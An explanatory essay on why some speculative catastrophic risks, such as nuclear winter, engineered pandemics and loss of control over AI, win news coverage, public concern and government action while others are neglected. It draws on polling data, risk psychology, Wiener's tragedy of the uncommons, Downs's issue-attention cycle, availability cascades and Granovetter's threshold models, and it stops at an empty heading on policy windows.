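# What Determines Whether a Speculative Catastrophic Risk Wins Public and Political Attention

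## What it means for a risk to win attention

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible disaster that is very large and has no precedent at that scale, so its probability has to be estimated from models or arguments rather than from counts of past events. Examples are nuclear winter (the cold and crop failure that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun), a pandemic from an engineered virus, and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They belong to a wider class, global catastrophic risks, which *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) describes as hazards that would ruin or end humanity as a whole.

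Some speculative catastrophic risks have at times received heavy news coverage and led governments to spend money or sign treaties, while others of similar or greater size have concerned only a few specialists. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the difference, among them vivid images and events, the way journalists present a danger, signs that experts agree, the persistence of well-placed advocates, and political conditions at the time. Testing these explanations requires a definition of "attention", because the word covers several things that often change independently.

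### Counted risks and argued risks

Road deaths are easier to predict than speculative catastrophes. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts the number of people killed on the world's roads in 2025 at 1.16 million, with the death rate down 21% since 2011. We can predict roughly how many people will die on the roads next year without a theory of car crashes, and the next count will show whether the prediction was right.

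Nuclear winter offers no such count. An expert who gives a probability for it is reporting the conclusion of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the overall estimate about a thousand times higher than the report's. Ord and his colleagues thought a one in a thousand chance of a flaw was, if anything, too low, since one statistical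 model estimated that between one and ten in a thousand biomedical papers would deserve retraction under close scrutiny.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the probability of disaster it supports, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so doubt should mostly raise it. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower a prediction that disaster is nearly certain.

Outsiders judging a speculative risk must largely decide whom to believe. Even when deaths are well counted, people don't necessarily worry most where the harm is greatest. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024) found that 21% of people in high-income countries named road accidents as the greatest risk to their safety in 2023, compared with 9% in low-income countries, although 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries.

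### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

**News attention** is how much coverage a risk gets and how many people look at it. Researchers measure it by counting Google searches, views of social media posts, or articles containing chosen words in a fixed group of newspapers. Article counts show what editors published, which may differ from what people read. Searches reflect the audience's interest more closely, but they track its priorities better on some issues than others. *Internet search data and issue salience* (2014) compared weekly Google searches in the United States with a long-running Gallup poll question. The searches worked as a measure for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but less well for other issues. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon, quoted in *Google trends*, compared unvalidated search data to a stack of surveys whose makers do not say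 whom they sampled or how they weighted the answers.

Article counts also don't capture framing, which means presenting one aspect of an issue as what the issue is about. Articles on AI may treat it as a question of jobs, children's safety or human extinction. Only the articles about extinction show news attention to a speculative catastrophic risk, but a search for "artificial intelligence" returns all three kinds.

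**Concern** is the worry people report when a pollster asks them a closed question, one that supplies both the risk and the possible answers. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asks people whether they are very worried, somewhat worried or not worried that each item on a list could cause them serious harm. The headline figure adds the first two answers together. People can say they are worried about any number of items without having to choose between them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, at least half of the adults asked were worried about each of the ten hazards on the list, from traffic to wildfires. A majority on such a question is therefore weak evidence that people want anyone to act on that hazard first.

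**Salience** is how high a risk ranks among the problems people think about without being prompted. Pollsters measure it with an open question, which names no topics. George Gallup developed the standard version in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Speculative risks are at a disadvantage when the question asks about "this country today", because most of them threaten the whole world and lie in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested how much the wording affects the answers. In September 2009 they asked each of about 900 American adults one of four versions of the question, chosen at random, and recorded the first problem each person named.

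| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% | 2% |

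A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later gave similar results: 2% named warming or the environment in answer to the first version of the question, and 21% in answer to the last. Global warming can therefore come near the bottom or at the top of the public's list, depending on the question. Almost no one named nuclear weapons in answer to any version, so wording cannot be the only reason people rarely name a speculative risk.

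A further difficulty with the open question is that people name an issue when it matters to them and is also going badly, as Wlezien (2003) pointed out in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. An issue's weight as a problem is its importance multiplied by the gap between what a person wants and what the person is getting, and the person names the issue with the largest product. Someone may care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, but on an ordinary day nothing has visibly gone wrong, so the gap is small and the person answers "prices". A recession widens the gap for the economy and crowds out other answers, though nobody has come to care less about those issues. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does little to help, since Jennings and Wlezien found that the two versions drew very similar answers in the United Kingdom.

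**Political action** is what governments do about a risk, including hearings, bills, laws, budgets, agencies and treaties. Official records make it easy to document, but comparing actions is harder because a hearing takes an afternoon and an agency may last for decades. Promises also need to be counted separately from spending. In July 2026 members of the United Nations adopted a declaration on road safety, which WHO reported commits them to national strategies with targets, timelines and budgets. A researcher who counts declarations would record a success at once, while one who counts money would have to wait until governments spent it.

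Governments sometimes act on risks that are not salient. Ord and colleagues note that governments spend large sums on assessing the risk from asteroids, yet Yeager's team did not need a category for asteroids when sorting the answers they collected. Knowing about a danger is also not enough to make officials act. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy, inside and outside government, and several thought better safeguards would come only after a disaster of some size.

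### Why a government can ignore a worried majority

Concern and salience can diverge widely. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 voters an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, and 20 of them (2%) name engineered pandemics. When the pollster later asks the same voters directly about engineered pandemics, 600 (60%) say they are very or somewhat concerned.

A minister now has to decide whether to push a bill that would put laboratories under strict inspection, paid for by a small tax. The 20 voters who named the risk may well reward her for passing it. The other 580 who expressed concern are thinking about prices, hospitals or crime, and will probably judge the government on those. Few of them will notice if she drops the bill, but if she passes it, all 1,000 voters will pay the tax and the laboratories will complain. She can shelve it, sincerely say she shares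 the public's concern, and lose almost no support.

The 60% is still useful to the bill's supporters, because it suggests that a cheap measure would meet little resistance and that many voters could be won over if some event brought the danger to mind. But it doesn't give the minister a reason to act this year. She may not even see the 2% figure. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) charted the issues that American voters most wanted candidates to discuss, but showed only answers given by at least 4% of them.

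Real polls show gaps of about the same size. In the 2023 World Risk Poll, 72% of adults worldwide said they felt threatened by climate change when interviewers asked about it, while 6% named climate change or severe weather as the greatest risk to their safety. Part of that gap arises because the first question covered the next 20 years and the second covered daily life. But a similar gap appears for road accidents, which are a daily danger. The National's *People in UAE more worried about road accidents than job losses* (2024) reported that 76% were worried about them, while 16% named them unprompted.

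People also underestimate how many others share their worry. In high-income countries, 49% of adults see climate change as a very serious threat, but only 20% think most others in their country do, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*. Pedro Conceição of the United Nations Development Programme argued there that people who think they are in a minority are less likely to speak up. Their silence would make a worried majority even easier to ignore.

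### The missing cases

Anyone studying why some risks win attention will naturally start with the ones that did. These are easy to find because they led to headlines, hearings and agencies, while a warning that nobody took up may have left only one article in a specialist journal.

This makes a list of famous risks a poor basis for an explanation. If every risk on the list came with a striking image, the image may have made the difference. But forgotten warnings may have come with striking images just as often, in which case the image explains nothing. We would need the forgotten cases to tell which is true, and the list leaves them out.

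Existing collections of cases all have some slant of this kind. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine Resources, describes Allan Mazur's book on 31 health alarms about technology. Mazur took the alarms from an earlier researcher's collection of public controversies between 1948 and 1971, so all of them had already won attention. The European Environment Agency's volumes *Late lessons from early warnings* have the opposite slant. Most of their cases are early warnings that nobody acted on, as Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

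Kuhlemann (2019) focused on neglected risks in *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, a talk at a Cambridge conference. She argued that "sexy" risks get the resources and air time, while complex, slowly developing ones lose out for reasons that have more to do with human psychology than with urgency. She may well be right, but her typology can only include risks that somebody has noticed, so it will miss the most neglected ones. A better method is to start with a fixed list, such as every hazard in an expert assessment from a given year, and then check which ones won attention. This is laborious for older warnings and may be impossible.

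### Heeded warnings and correct warnings

Mazur's cases suggest that whether people or governments respond to a warning has little to do with whether the danger is real. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of the 31 alarms valid and 13 mistaken, and the alarms that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as the others. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agents or advocacy groups, and so did alarms that did not come amid a run of other scares. These are loose rules, and Rachel Carson was an exception to both. She wrote *Silent Spring*, which warned of the pesticide DDT and helped start the modern environmental movement, as a journalist and citizen, at a time when other health scares were fresh in the public's memory.

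Estimates of how often warnings prove false differ widely between studies. Hansen and Tickner's study examined 88 alleged false alarms, and Irish Environment reports that only four were confirmed: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. That is about 5%, compared with 42% in Mazur's collection. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected that the study counted a warning as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and the evidence of low risk was strong. The objection is fair if the figure is used as an error rate, because the definition excludes every mistaken warning that governments ignored, and those warnings are also the most likely to go unrecorded.

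Hindsight is even less useful for judging speculative catastrophic risks. If governments act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome looks the same whether they prevented a catastrophe or wasted their money. If they do nothing and no disaster follows, the danger may have been imaginary, or there may have been a real one-in-fifty chance of disaster. Whether a risk won attention is therefore no evidence of whether it was real.

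Theories can propose causes for why some risks win attention. Case histories can show the order of events, and statistical studies can show what rises and falls together. Experiments can show whether a message changes the answers of people who receive it, and polls can show how many people report a worry at a given date. Comparing recent warnings about AI can show how differently the public and governments received similar messages within a few years.

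## Theories of how people judge dangers they have never seen

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean when they call something risky. *Rating the Risks* describes how they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group), members of a local club, and experts to order 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

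The experts' scores followed the annual deaths from each activity very closely, while lay people's scores followed them only loosely. Students and League members ranked nuclear power first, and experts ranked it much lower. Much of the gap came from what lay people expected in a bad year. Nearly 40% of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

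Slovic's team also asked people to rate each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many at once. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people usually saw voluntary risks as well known and controllable. A factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine characteristics to two. The first, dread, separates everyday hazards from those that people find horrifying, catastrophic and likely to kill. The second, unfamiliarity, separates old, well-understood hazards from new ones whose effects are delayed or poorly known. Ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk scores of students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine characteristics predicted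 the experts' scores.

This method, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, suggests that speculative catastrophic risks should frighten people a great deal, since most are dreadful and unfamiliar. But Slovic's participants rated hazards from a list they were given, so their scores measure something close to concern rather than salience.

### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall.

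People misjudge dangers in a similar way. In a 1978 study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the papers' selective coverage. Editors may have picked deaths that readers already found striking, so the correlation doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors.

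Experience can also make people underestimate danger. Residents of flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and research from the 1960s found that they treated recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but people then take fewer precautions, and each flood does so much more damage that the average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky suggests that people similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano around 73,000 BCE, a possible near miss, happened long before writing existed.

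### Why small chances can frighten as much as large ones

People who have a danger in mind may pay little attention to how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a possible $20 penalty instead. Some participants heard that the chance of the bad outcome was 1%, and others that it was 99%.

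The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Those sums are fairly close to the average losses of 20 cents and $19.80. To avoid an electric shock, the median participant would pay $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance. The higher probability added only $3, presumably because people were reacting to the thought of the shock, which is just as unpleasant at either probability.

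Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe the same pattern outside the laboratory. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly raised their overall risk of dying. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also point out that availability can push people either way, so that they neglect a risk if no example comes to mind and may greatly overreact if one does. We should therefore expect attention to a rare danger to jump instead of growing in step with the evidence.

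It's less clear that the shock result applies to global catastrophes. Everyone has some idea of what a shock feels like, but few can imagine what it would be like for harvests to fail on every continent.

### The numbing of feeling

The size of a catastrophe may make it harder to care about. In Slovic's model, people can pay attention to a single person in need and picture that person's situation, which produces the feeling that leads them to help. Statistics about thousands of victims produce no such picture. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found in experiments on charitable giving that compassion may start to decline with the second endangered life. Describing several victims as a single unit reversed the decline.

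A well-known example is the response to the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold after newspapers published the photograph. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May received much less coverage. However, the number of dead was not the only difference between the two events, since Kurdi's death came with a memorable photograph and the later drownings followed months of similar news.

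The experimental evidence is also mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared charity appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in effectiveness. So compassion may not shrink as the number of victims rises, but the argument about catastrophes depends only on feeling growing far more slowly than the number of deaths. If eight billion deaths feel only slightly worse than eight million, people will have little sense of what sets the larger disaster apart.

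### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, added a political and legal cause to these psychological ones. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each gain by taking more until they have used it up. Societies often avoid that outcome. Wiener argued in a 2005 book review that scarcity usually gives a signal, such as a rising price, and that markets and governments have time to respond, but a rare catastrophe may give no signal before it happens.

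Wiener names three causes of neglect. First, people have no memory of such a catastrophe, so it doesn't come to mind when they think about what might go wrong. Second, the number of potential victims is too large to arouse sympathy, an effect known as mass numbing. Third, the threat of punishment does little to restrain those who might cause the disaster, which he calls "underdeterrence."

The threat of damages doesn't deter a large enough catastrophe, because courts couldn't collect them. LawAI makes this argument about harm from AI systems, noting that the award would bankrupt whoever was liable, or that the legal system might no longer be working. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a laboratory with a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the world is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it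 owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would therefore lose money by spending $50 million a year on a safety system, even if the system prevented far more than that in expected harm. LawAI proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

Politicians have weak incentives too, because voters can see what a precaution costs but can't see the disaster it prevented.

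In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) concludes that the best argument for acting early against a disaster that might end civilisation is that we can't learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. With most risks, a government can pass a rule, watch what happens and revise it, but Wiener argues that this approach is itself dangerous for such a disaster. He adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. For instance, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

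Wiener's theory also leads to a testable prediction. The public often worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced and remembers vividly, but he expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also neglect extinction because they don't think it would be much worse than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

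Someone who counts deaths will choose the first difference, while someone who thinks mainly about the loss of humanity's whole future will choose the second, and so treats extinction as uniquely bad. Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share of each group who judged extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
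|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the scenario left out the immediate deaths, although the sterility version had no statistically significant effect in the American sample. Adding a few sentences about the future had a larger effect, which suggests that many people who answer the basic question haven't thought about what would come afterwards. Without any prompting, 86% of people recruited for their commitment to reducing extinction risks judged extinction uniquely bad (though there were only 28 people in this group).

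Schubert and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. It can't explain much of it, because even a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would justify an enormous effort to prevent it. In a separate American sample, people rated how strongly they felt that human extinction needs to be prevented, and the average was 6 out of 7.

### A sum that persuades few people

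Suppose some danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The figure is invented, but the calculation works for any probability:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths a year

The expected loss of 800,000 lives a year is about 70% of the number of people killed on the world's roads in 2025. Wiener's 2005 review cites a value of $7 million per life, which the US government used in assessing health regulations. At that value, the expected loss would be $5.6 trillion a year. The judge Richard Posner, whose book Wiener was reviewing, used only $50,000 per life, assuming that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. That still puts the loss at $40 billion a year, so a programme that cut the danger by a tenth would be worth up to $4 billion a year.

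The sum moves so few people partly because 800,000 deaths a year is only an average. In 9,999 years out of 10,000 there are none, and a person who lives to 80 has a better than 99% chance of never seeing the catastrophe. Road deaths, by contrast, happen every day, and most people have heard of a victim.

People can also have good reasons to resist this calculation of expected deaths. A sceptic who thinks the true chance is 1 in 10 million will get 800 expected deaths a year instead of 800,000. Wiener also notes that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows as we consider lower probabilities. A government that accepts the calculation for one danger will soon hear the same argument for many others.

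But doubt about the probability doesn't explain most people's answers. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. That is roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the figure used in the calculation above. Asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median participant said 30%. In China the medians were 15% and 40%. These were small online samples, and people's estimates may depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study, only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

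People's stated priorities also depended on how the question was asked. In one survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked this goal against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching participants to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Afterwards, they gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5% compared with 12%. In another experiment, participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the probability of extinction that they required before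 making it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. People seem to set their priorities without relying on this calculation, perhaps by giving more weight to those suffering now.

### Kuhlemann's opposite complaint

Wiener worries about the neglect of sudden catastrophes, while Kuhlemann thinks they already get too much attention compared with slow ones. She argues that people play down the slow ones or redefine them as some other kind of problem. She attributes this partly to "creep", in which conditions worsen slightly each year, so people get used to each change and no single moment seems to call for action. She thinks some slow risks may be more urgent than all the dramatic ones.

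Kuhlemann's claim that a sudden global disaster gets more attention than a slow one conflicts with Wiener's view that societies often handle gradual problems well because they have time to notice and adapt. Part of the disagreement comes from their different comparisons. A sudden global disaster could get more attention than a slow one and still get much less than crime or road accidents. But they still disagree about whether slow change works as a warning. Wiener's answer depends on a signal that costs people something, such as a higher price. Where damage builds up without one, Kuhlemann's account is more convincing.

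### Why some unprecedented dangers were noticed anyway

The main objection to these theories is that they predict too much neglect. Every speculative catastrophic risk is unprecedented, threatens huge numbers of people and is only weakly deterred, so if those features were enough to cause neglect, the public would have ignored every one. Yet nuclear power frightened Slovic's participants, although no reactor accident had killed anything like 10,000 people. They also worried about it more than experts did, the opposite of what Wiener's theory predicts for rare catastrophes. Wiener acknowledged in 2005 that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks.

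Defenders of the availability heuristic can reply that a film, a picture or a detailed story may be enough for people to imagine an event they haven't lived through. In a 1993 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways, and $7.44 for the whole trip. They offered the most for the narrowest policy, perhaps because an attack on a particular flight is easier to picture.

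This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If we call a risk "available" whenever it has won attention and "unavailable" whenever it hasn't, the theory fits every case without explaining why some risks win attention. Researchers would need to measure how easily people can picture each danger before it becomes famous, and then see which ones win attention. They would also have to allow for availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they hear more people repeating it.

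Even a successful test would explain only part of the pattern, because officials sometimes act without public pressure, as government spending on asteroids shows.

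## Theories of how dangers compete for news coverage and government time

Psychological theories explain how people react to a danger once they think of it. But most people hear about speculative catastrophic risks from journalists, campaigners or officials, who pass on only a few of the warnings they receive. Sociologists and political scientists have studied how this selection works, and why one danger can get far more attention than another that is equally dreadful.

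### Limited room for problems

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. People compete to have problems discussed in "public arenas", such as newspapers and legislative committees, and each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A front page might hold six stories, and a committee might have time for forty hearings a year. Anyone promoting a new problem has to displace an old one and then keep newer ones from displacing it, which requires continually presenting the problem in dramatic terms.

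Success in one arena helps in the others. A hearing gives reporters a story, the story brings letters to legislators, and the letters justify another hearing. This produces a steep hierarchy. According to Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number keep some attention through the work of professionals and activists, and most stay on the margins.

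Speculative risks provide little drama. A war produces new events every day, while the only news about nuclear winter might be one revised climate model every few years. Such a risk can lose public and political attention even though nobody has refuted the warning.

If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, coverage of established problems should fall when a big new story arrives, and the same warning should get more attention in a quiet week than at the start of a war. Steady coverage of older problems through such a shock would be evidence against their theory. The internet may have loosened the limits on coverage a little. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* found that blogs had more room for new claims than traditional arenas, but few blogs gained recognition, and bloggers still had to compete for mainstream coverage.

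### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs thought that attention also fades for reasons of its own. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in American domestic problems usually passes through five stages:

1. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event or some other trigger alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
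3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and another problem is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals.

The third stage is the turning point. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that millions of people like to drive.

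Downs expected this pattern only for problems that most people don't suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting or have stopped being so. Speculative catastrophes meet the first condition. Nobody is suffering from them yet, so there are no victims to keep raising the subject. Only some meet the second condition, since research on dangerous viruses has powerful supporters but asteroid impacts don't result from human activity. If Downs's argument extends beyond the social problems he wrote about, support for asteroid defence should last longer than support for restricting a profitable technology.

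Downs's explanation and Hilgartner and Bosk's both predict that interest will decline, so we can't tell from a decline alone which is right. If cost is the main cause, interest should drop after a government publishes the price of addressing the problem or proposes a tax. It should drop when a rival story breaks if the main cause is crowding. Some problems may not fit either pattern well. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) complained that theories of how problems become public issues mainly describe the first burst of coverage and neglect coverage that continues.

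### Social amplification of risk

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues asked why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong reactions. They compared news of a hazard to a signal passing through "amplification stations", such as scientists, reporters, campaign groups and government agencies. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing which facts to pass on and what to compare them with. The reaction can then lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which may hurt companies that had no part in the original accident.

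Kasperson's account implies that the wider consequences of an accident depend more on how people report and interpret it than on how many people it kills. This would be wrong if accidents with similar death tolls did similar economic and political damage even when the press covered them very differently.

The framework is harder to apply to speculative catastrophes. To call a reaction amplified, we need some idea of what a proportionate reaction would be. Experts disagree about that for most speculative catastrophes, so anyone who describes public alarm about one as "amplified" is taking a side in that disagreement.

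### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combined the availability heuristic with two social motives to explain why individuals pass on a warning.

One reason people accept a claim about a danger is that others believe it. Kuran and Sunstein call the resulting spread of belief an informational cascade. Suppose Ann says that a waste dump is dangerous. Ben has doubts but trusts Ann, so he agrees. Carla would have ignored Ann alone, but she takes two believers seriously. Dev hears three people agree and doesn't look any further, though only Ann had any information of her own.

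The other motive is to protect one's reputation. Carla may privately think the dump is harmless but agree with Ann and Ben to avoid seeming callous. Dev can't see her doubts, so he takes her agreement as evidence that the dump is dangerous. As more people repeat the claim, examples of the danger come to mind more easily, and the remaining sceptics meet fewer people who share their doubts.

An informational cascade requires that most people lack reliable information and that some are easier to convince than others. If everyone were equally easy to convince, they would all change their minds at once or not at all. A reputational cascade also requires people who will adjust what they say in public to protect their reputations. Speculative catastrophes are good candidates for cascades because hardly anyone can check a climate model themselves.

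Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste, and the canal overflowed in 1976. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but judged that they posed no threat. Local newspapers carried frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests. She and her neighbours later decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs".

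That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Anyone who urged caution risked accusations of a cover-up. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone. Follow-up studies by the state health department had found no abnormal health trends, but studies of so few families could easily miss a small rise in a rare disease. It is therefore clearer that the response went beyond the evidence than that the danger was imaginary.

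A cascade can spread a true claim as readily as a false one, because people respond to what others seem to believe. It can also suppress a true claim. If people treat anyone who warns about global warming as a fanatic, those who privately agree will keep quiet, and their silence will make the warning look even less credible. Kuran and Sunstein think availability entrepreneurs perform a public service when they break that silence. They also argue that the same people with the same facts can end up alarmed or calm, depending on which reports they hear first.

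This theory predicts that when concern for reputation is driving a cascade, people will express more alarm in public than in an anonymous survey. If they express the same level of alarm in both, they are probably sincere, though they may still have copied their beliefs from one another.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued in *Fear of Democracy* that Sunstein's approach to risk overlooks culture. They said that when governments regulate a risk, they also endorse one side's view of how society should be, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. People may therefore resist a warning because of what it implies about their way of life, even if many others repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein's theory partly allows for this, since they expect some cascades to spread within one group but not beyond it.

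### How one person can decide the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much a cascade can depend on a single person. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

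If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

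r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. With one person rioting, r is 1%. In the original crowd F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd F(1%) is only 1%, so it stops.

Suppose the 100 people are scientists deciding whether to endorse a warning in public. In one case, all of them endorse it, and newspapers report that scientists are alarmed. In the other, 99 of the scientists are the same, but only one endorses it, and newspapers report a lone eccentric. The warning's wording and evidence would not explain the difference in coverage, because they are the same in both cases.

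Joint statements can get round the gap. An organiser could privately ask each scientist, "Would you sign if 49 others did?" In the altered crowd, exactly 50 people would say yes. Once the organiser published their names, the other 50 would join one at a time.

Granovetter didn't test his model on real events. He took people's thresholds as given and assumed that people follow them exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated people who sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of 3%. Each group's thresholds came from a bell curve with an average of 25 and the spread at which Granovetter's outcomes were most sensitive to chance. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached almost full participation, and the rest failed. With errors, participation rose to 100%, and the differences between groups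 nearly vanished within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 got there within 10 rounds, but groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

These results suggest that luck matters most among the first few people to hear a warning, such as a dozen specialists or a handful of editors. In a large public, someone is likely to speak up unprompted and keep the warning spreading. A warning that has failed for years could therefore spread suddenly without any new evidence.

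### Policy windows and focusing events

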